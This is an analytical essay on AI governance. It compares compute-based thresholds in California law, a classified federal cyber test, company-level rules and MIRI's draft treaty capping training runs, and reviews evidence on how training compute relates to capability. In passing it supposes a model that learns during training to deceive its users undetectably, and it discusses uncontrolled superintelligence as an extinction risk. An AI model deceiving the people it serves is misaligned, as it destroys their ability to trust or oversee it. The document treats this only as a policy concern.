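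In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

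Newsom gave no example of a small model that was as dangerous as a large one. If such models appear, lawmakers will need another rule for them, but that alone is no reason to ignore the large ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold but mostly requires disclosure. This suggests that he objected less to selecting models by compute than to the duties the earlier bill imposed on their developers.

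### Testing abilities instead

The veto message presents thresholds for cost and compute as an alternative to evaluating a system's actual risks. Tests are a more direct measure than FLOP of what lawmakers care about, and they can identify a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses.

The main objection is that some filter is needed to decide which models to test. Transformer argued in 2024 that without one, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous abilities on every new model, including thousands that were very unlikely to have any. Start-ups would find this much harder to afford than Google or OpenAI would.

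Regulators could reduce the cost by running a cheap general benchmark first and using the expensive tests only on models that did well on it. Transformer considered a similar rule, which would cover any model that performed about as well as those above the compute threshold. It called this "a bit of a fudge" but thought it might be necessary. A test score would still come too late to trigger early protection of the weights against theft.

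Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute, but they also raise another problem with using tests as a legal trigger. If the law applies only once a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one, or not to publish what it finds. The public depends on these companies for much of what it knows about the risks. Heim and Koessler's plan avoids part of this problem by using compute to determine who has to run the tests. A developer above the threshold must test even if it hasn't found a dangerous ability, although it could still test badly.

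### The classified cyber benchmark

The US federal government has adopted an ability test instead of a FLOP threshold. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, giving several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

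Under the executive order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies for the framework. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing or approval requirement. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). The article describes the order as a response to new models, particularly a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sacks said the framework was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version.

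A test of hacking ability avoids most of the faults of a FLOP total. A model qualifies if it is good enough at hacking, whatever its size. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model specifically for it.

But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone design a pathogen. The government also sees only the models that developers choose to bring to it. That may work with a few cooperative companies, but it gives the government no way to find a capable model whose developer does not come forward.

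Outsiders cannot judge whether the cutoff is sensible. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) objects that neither the public nor independent researchers can check a classified standard. A FLOP figure in a statute is much cruder, but anyone can read and dispute it.

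### Rules on uses

Newsom wanted the law to consider where and how people use a system, and the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers also suggest regulating the riskiest applications. Heim and Koessler agree for harms such as discrimination in hiring.

Rules on uses work less well for dangers that arise before anyone uses the model. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that such rules allow unsafe development and then restrict what people may do with the systems, with no way to enforce the restrictions on either. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will usually be unable to detect this and may themselves be deceived.

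Rules on uses can also burden far more companies than a compute threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever an AI system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to services or opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill defined such decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Lawmakers could write a narrower bill, but they would still have to predict which uses of a general-purpose model will matter.

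### Rules on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier and expect that group to change much more slowly than its models do.

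Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight through a failure in its procedures, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, a foreign government could steal an important training method from a careless AI company, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems, and neither risk depends on how much compute any model was trained with. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold.

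Supervising companies would also remove the need to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and recombine old ones. A company could regularly report any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its systems, and report major decisions as they came up.

The law would still need a way to pick the companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers work on models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so lawyers could argue about a company's aims instead of its FLOP. Picking companies by their spending also has problems. According to Transformer, money spent on a model is a worse guide to its performance than training compute. Spending is also harder for outsiders to check, because a cloud provider can confirm roughly how many chips a customer rented but not what the customer pays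 in salaries.

A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They also describe a mixed version, in which a company that trains at least one model with more than 10^26 FLOP takes on duties covering its whole business. They call this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. California's SB 53 works partly this way. Both SB 53 and Anthropic's federal proposal combine a FLOP threshold with a test of company size.

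A rule for the largest companies does not cover dangerous models from smaller ones, which was Newsom's original worry. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a future in which models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They think large developers would still need supervision then, and that governments should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate the remaining models.

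## The case for a hard limit on the size of training runs

Most supporters and critics of compute thresholds accept that companies will train ever more powerful models, and disagree about how to supervise those models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks there are some models nobody should train. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute.

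In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think companies may build an AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks before anyone knows how to control its aims, and that this would plausibly cause human extinction. The halt they propose would last until researchers had solved the control problem, which could take decades.

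### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join later. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run it under a council on which both countries have a veto. The draft sorts training runs by compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
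| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times that much compute. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also over the limit. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

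In the monitored range, a developer would have to show the agency its training code and data. The agency could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw worrying abilities. It could also exempt work it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24.

People could keep using models that already exist. In mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could take those back. The separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is meant to stop anyone from improving these models very much. It still leaves room for ordinary fine-tuning, since it is about 200 times what the preference-learning step for Tülu 405B took.

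The treaty would also move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

### Why the limit is so low

The MIRI team would rather limit what models can do. But as its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains, developers learn a model's abilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain a dangerous one.

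Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Scaling laws don't help much, because nobody can reliably translate a model's loss into real-world abilities and the laws assume that methods and data quality stay the same. Hooker counted such gaps against thresholds, but MIRI draws the opposite conclusion. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

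Two further considerations favor a lower limit. First, AI companies were saying in 2025 that they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Second, the team expected the treaty to take effect one to two years after it published the draft. By then, better methods would have made a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2025.

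The team recommends staying below the ability of the best existing models, though its goal is not to freeze AI at its current level. It expects the truly unacceptable level of ability to lie somewhere above those models, but it can't tell how far above.

### Why a cap has to meet a higher standard than a filter

A law that uses compute to select which models it covers can still work despite many mistakes. If an efficient model stays under 10^26 FLOP, California misses one transparency report, and the legislature can later change the definition. A cap is meant to prevent a certain kind of model from ever existing, so it fails if even one developer builds such a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, no matter how many others obey.

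Scher and colleagues make a similar point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably kept the number of nuclear-armed states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. Most people would call that a partial success, but the team thinks a single superintelligence built outside an AI agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

A cap also does more harm than a filter when it catches a harmless model. The filter only makes the developer run some tests and fill in paperwork, while the cap prevents the model and any good it would have done. For this reason, Heim and Koessler thought compute was too crude a measure to justify permanent restrictions. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up useful AI, but they think even a 10 per cent chance of extinction justifies the loss. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower has little reason to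 accept a cap based on such a crude measure.

Developers also have a much stronger incentive to evade a cap than to evade the light duties in the state laws. Under the treaty, they would build better models mainly by getting more out of the permitted compute, with better methods or better data.

### How the treaty tries to make the limit hold

The draft therefore also restricts research. Countries would control or ban work that greatly improves general-purpose models or greatly reduces the compute they need. The restrictions would also cover more efficient AI chips, training spread across unmonitored sites, and training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

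Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute alone would soon stop working. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued during the halt, an ability that took 10^24 FLOP at the start would take 10^22 after a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs of that size. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the yearly fall is between 16-fold and 60-fold, which would shorten this to between one and two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

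In the monitored range, inspectors would read the training code and allow only techniques on an approved list. MIRI expects this list to contain methods that existed before the treaty. A new method in the code would also be evidence that someone had broken the research rules.

The draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so compute spent on generating text does not count towards any of the limits. But it includes data generation and curation among the methods used to build frontier models, so the approved list could restrict them. For training runs below 10^22 FLOP, nobody would check the methods or the data.

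The agency would test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits were still low enough. Its director could lower them immediately in an emergency, but keeping them lower for more than thirty days would require approval from both the United States and China. This requirement protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, but it also lets either country block a lasting reduction.

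Enforcing the research rules would be harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments could interview many of them and rely partly on whistleblowers. They admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### The gamble on existing methods and data

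MIRI calls the 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble. The world would be betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using the methods and data quality available when the treaty starts, and that any illegal research afterwards would not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

The evidence for the first bet was fairly good when the team made it. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was close to the best models of August 2025 and was far from superintelligent. But the bet gets worse the longer governments wait, because every improvement that developers make before the treaty starts counts as an existing method. That includes improvements in data, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests may explain most of the gains usually credited to algorithms. Once the treaty starts, developers could also use their strongest existing models as teachers for new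 ones.

The team has not changed the numbers since. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) repeats all three, and Scher and colleagues kept the 10^24 and 10^22 limits in the July 2026 conference version. Their reasoning would now support a lower figure, because after the draft they estimated that efficiency was improving much faster than it had assumed. They do say that negotiators should treat the numbers as a best guess and revise them.

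### If far less compute is enough

In a LessWrong comment on MIRI's explanation, a reader suggested that 10^20 FLOP might be enough to build a superintelligence. That is a fifth of the compute used in one step of Tülu 405B's post-training. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about 27 hours, and a typical home computer, with a tenth to a third of the chip's capacity, would need three to eleven days. No government could enforce a limit that low, so the commenter argued that any plan should avoid depending on one.

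The comment includes no calculation for the figure, and no known method comes close to it. But Scher and colleagues share part of the worry. They point out that today's models need far more data than a person does to learn, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. They also accept that the agreement would fail if someone developed a successful alternative to deep learning that needed little compute. The cap would then add nothing, and the agreement would depend entirely on the ban on research.

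### What a limit on training leaves alone

Another objection is that a moratorium on training would not stop models from becoming more capable in other ways, such as through better tools, better instructions and longer reasoning. Developers now replace models so quickly that they rarely discover everything a model can do, and a halt would give them years to try. This work needs little more than ordinary software and inference, so it is also very hard to regulate.

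The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift of compute to inference after release could "derail" regulation based on training compute. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow of MIRI's governance team, tested this argument on benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (August 2026). Longer reasoning improved scores only up to a point, and models trained with more compute still did better at any given length of reasoning.

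Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a developer needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The paper's example, from a test of graduate-level science questions, implies a smaller increase. To match a model that had ten times the training compute and used about 111,000 tokens, a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million, roughly 14 times as many. At either ratio, inference can make up part of the difference, but the plateau makes it unlikely that a model at the treaty's limit could match one trained with a thousand times as much compute.

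Ord described a second route, in which a model reasons at length to produce high-quality training data for a better model of similar size. Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence for this circumstantial but "harder to dismiss", because the cost of producing such data is falling fast. A limit on the compute used to update a model does little to block this route.

The treaty would not regulate prompting or other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged, although the agency would watch for sudden improvements in old models. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable only while existing models cannot do serious damage or automate AI research. If they could, governments would also have to control inference, which would be far more intrusive. In August 2025 the team did not think models had clearly reached that point. Developers have since trained much stronger models, which the treaty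 would leave in use.

### The distance from current law

No existing law forbids training a model of any size. Another LessWrong commenter warned that policymakers would probably dismiss a 10^24 limit because current rules do not treat models of that size as frontier models. The commenter also thought lawmakers had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. One of the treaty's authors replied that the team had concentrated on the safety analysis.

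American politics makes a treaty unlikely soon. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto of any AI law. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A formal treaty would also need two-thirds of the Senate, which is why Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, calls it a "non-starter" in Shapira's interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. He adds that nobody yet has the technology to check confidently that China has stopped. Scher and colleagues agree that remote monitoring is not ready, and their draft relies on inspectors inside the data centres instead.

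MIRI replies that political will is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a near miss could change it quickly. Harris similarly expects an AI disaster with many deaths to lead Trump to negotiate directly with Xi Jinping. MIRI also proposes reaching a hard limit in stages. The US and Chinese governments would first start tracking their own chips and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, using compute to decide which runs to report. Binding limits would come after they had tested ways to verify them.

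Other researchers have proposed a pause that would not require counting FLOP, which several of them described in October 2026 in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that only run approved models, in some cases with the model's weights built into the circuits. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available. Anyone who wanted to train a model well beyond today's best would then have to secretly divert hundreds of thousands of the remaining training chips for months or years. The researchers think such a pause could last a decade or more, but this depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

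## Does training compute still predict capability?

MIRI's cap and the legal thresholds rely on training compute as a rough indicator of what a model can do. Researchers had good evidence for this link when lawmakers chose their figures. The evidence has since weakened because developers have found ways to get very different abilities from the same number of FLOP.

### What scaling laws predict

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text that was not in its training data. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the actual token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if it typically gave it a probability of one half.

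Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as compute rises. In their simplest form:

loss ≈ floor + a × (training compute)^(−b)

The floor is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. Researchers find the constants a and b by training a series of small models. Because b does not change, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If one tenfold increase removes a fifth of it, the next removes a fifth of what is left. Developers use these curves to decide whether an expensive run is worth its price.

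Forecasts of a model's loss can be good. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes one by the Marin project, which builds language models in the open. The team published a predicted loss of 2.252 when it launched a mixture-of-experts run of 10^23 FLOP, and the finished model had a lower loss.

A curve like Marin's applies to one training recipe. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI compared 231 language models from many developers by loss, training compute and publication date, and found that larger runs clearly had lower loss. Erben and colleagues reproduce their 2024 data.

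It is still hard to predict a model's abilities from its loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of several OpenAI models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The typical probability of the right token therefore rose only from about 37 to 40 per cent, yet GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step. At about 0.76, or 47 per cent, a later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki writes that it was not clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels.

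### From loss to test scores

Owen (2024) and Pimpale and colleagues (2025) also compared compute with test scores directly. Based on these studies, Erben and colleagues see a weak link between compute and average performance, which they consider good enough to predict scores on existing tests.

*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, by Denain, gives a rough size for the effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they misunderstood the question format. Above 10^24, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On MATH Level 5, the hardest part of a mathematics test, it added about 17 points, but with much more variation between models.

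When a developer keeps its compute secret, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the data in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and usually by less than five. That is fairly accurate for quantities that range over several powers of ten. The method overestimated the compute for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient Chinese model, at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when DeepSeek had used about 10^24.

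These correlations probably make compute look more important than it is. Models released later have usually had both more compute and better methods, and Epoch AI notes that general ability correlates strongly with release date as well as with compute. Epoch AI also derived some of its compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from test scores, so using them to show that compute predicts scores would be circular.

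### Less compute for the same ability

Algorithmic progress is the main reason a given number of FLOP does not correspond to a fixed level of capability over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better architectures, optimization methods and data cut the compute needed to train an equally good model about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives the same rate and attributes it to new training techniques and better data. Progress is slower in other areas of computing, where better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling compute every one or two years.

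Suppose that a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have some worrying ability. With the compute needed falling threefold each year, a developer can train a model with the same ability using a third of the compute after one year and a twenty-seventh, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, after three. That is below both the American threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Even if chips get no cheaper, the cost of renting them for the training run falls from about $125 million to under $5 million over the three years.

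Over time, the threshold also covers different models from the ones lawmakers had in mind. After three years, a training run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold produces a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. The law then doesn't cover new models as capable as the ones that first worried lawmakers, and the weakest models it covers are far more capable than before.

Newer estimates are higher. At MIRI's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, a fixed threshold would become obsolete much sooner. This table shows how much compute a developer would need at each rate to match a model that initially took 10^26 FLOP to train.

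| Years later | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 16-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The requirement falls below 10^25 after a little over two years at threefold a year, and after ten months at 16-fold. The figures in the lower right of the table are calculations, not forecasts, because nobody has observed the faster rates continuing for three years.

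The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's 2024 figure is based on the loss of pre-trained models. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that it covers innovations only up to the first half of 2023, so it leaves out the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. MIRI grouped models by their test scores and measured how quickly the least compute needed for each level fell. Test scores reflect everything a developer does after pre-training, including any benefit from optimising for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

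DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used about a tenth as much compute as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. At threefold a year, five months of progress would have cut the compute requirement only by a factor of about 1.6. DeepSeek's engineers had found a more compact way to store the data that attention needs, improved the mixture-of-experts design, and trained the model to predict several tokens at a time. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.

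The rate may also be rising because AI systems now do part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI models, examined Anthropic's work from inside the company in 2026. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Some of the gain may have come from extra compute, since the figure measures ability rather than efficiency.

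### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning training further weakens the link between compute and capability. OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known case. It probably started from GPT-4o, although OpenAI has not confirmed this. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared GPT-4o with o1-high, the version of o1 that reasons longest. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 50 per cent on MATH Level 5, while o1-high scored 77 and 95 per cent. The researchers think OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute for the additional training.

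On Denain's trend, 10% more compute should have added about half a percentage point on GPQA Diamond. The actual gain was 29 points, which would have taken roughly 260 times as much compute on that trend. The comparison is rough, and it overstates the gain from training because o1-high also uses far more inference per answer than GPT-4o. Reasoning training gives some improvement even when the length of the reasoning stays the same. Its larger effect is to teach a model to make good use of much longer reasoning, about 30 times as long in one comparison, and that extra inference doesn't count as training compute.

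DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clearer case because DeepSeek published how it trained the model. The company trained the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 using only reinforcement learning, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. At the start, the model solved 10 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. After 8,000 steps, it solved 71 per cent. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

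Both examples come from mathematics and science, where a computer can easily check answers and where reasoning training works best. General ability also rose, but less dramatically. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have increased by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

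Reasoning training can make a model better than its predecessor even with less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this happened with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, scored 138. The new reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because it rests on little data and varies from test to test.

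The disagreement about what these gains mean resurfaced in December 2026. Pachocki had proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, based partly on pre-training loss, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor their models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists the figures Kaplan compared. The scores are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

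| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on pre-training loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

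Pachocki had already conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases ability without lowering the loss. He thinks pre-training creates a model's abilities and later training draws them out. If he is right, pre-training compute still sets some kind of ceiling on what a reasoning model can do. But no one has shown where that ceiling is, and developers kept drawing out more ability for years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's published losses barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. On those figures, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. The comparison may not be exact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly due to measurement error.

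### Claude models below the American threshold

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether the most capable models still took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than that, and some took much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said these included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. He thought people generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

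McCandlish also concluded that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some very capable models. He said it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. He defended Anthropic's proposal to use 10^25 instead and said regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI speeds up research.

If McCandlish's total covers everything that California counts, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under Senate Bill 53, and Anthropic did not have to publish a transparency report for them. But he gave no figure for any model and did not explain what his total includes. If it leaves out reinforcement learning, for example, it is lower than the total California counts. He said "most" models, so one or more may have exceeded the threshold, and those could be the most capable.

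Anthropic has an interest in the result, since the disclosure supports its proposal and advertises its efficiency. But the disclosure also hurts Anthropic competitively. McCandlish also expects a lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most other developers', because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

The disclosure is lower than many outside estimates but does not necessarily contradict them. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, puts Claude Mythos at about 10^27 FLOP, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that was probably Mythos 5. The essay's estimate starts from the chips Anthropic could have used. A 300-megawatt data centre can run about 200,000 H100s, which have a combined peak of about 4 × 10^20 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, three months of training comes to about 1.3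 × 10^27 FLOP. The method estimates how much compute was available to Anthropic, not how much it used, and Mythos may be among the exceptions. David Sacks's remark that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP may likewise be true of the largest models but not of most Claude models.

Anthropic had expected its models to grow more than this. In 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the correction on his blog. Epoch AI extrapolated earlier trends to project that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 by the start of 2027. That projection may be too high if other developers are equally economical with compute.

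### Compute estimates beside capability scores

The table below compares estimates of training compute with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It leaves out models whose compute Epoch AI derived from test scores. The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are those the MIRI team used. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative, and its figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

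| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | 140 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139 |
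| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 143 |

DeepSeek-V2 came out fourteen months after GPT-4 and nearly matched it with about a twentieth of the training compute. If the compute needed for that level of ability fell steadily over the period, it fell about 14-fold a year, close to the lower end of MIRI's range.

The models from early 2025 are harder for defenders of thresholds to explain. Grok 3 took over a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, but their scores were almost the same, with overlapping margins of error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher than either. At the time, only Grok 3 was above the American threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 was below even the European one.

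Large pre-training runs also disappointed their developers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said OpenAI seemed to think GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI, most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the pattern McCandlish disclosed had already begun.

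A similar comparison for the end of 2026 is impossible because the compute figures are missing. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, but their developers have not published the compute, and Epoch AI does not trust scores as a guide to the compute of reasoning models. Missing figures also affect comparisons between open-weight and closed models. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader noticed that the best open-weight models seemed to use about a tenth as much compute as the best closed ones. The reply was that this probably reflected how few compute figures existed for closed models, especially recent ones.

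### Ranking models of the same generation

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still reply that a regulator only needs the models trained with the most compute to be, on the whole, the most capable of their time. When methods improve for everyone, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, but the ranking of models can stay the same. That is why Erben and colleagues want a threshold that picks out the leading 10 to 20 models and moves with them.

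The reply works well for models that one developer trains in one way. Epoch AI estimates that the three sizes of Llama 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, took about 7 × 10^23, 6 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The 3.1 versions, which Meta released on the same day in July 2024, scored 115, 125 and 129, rising with compute.

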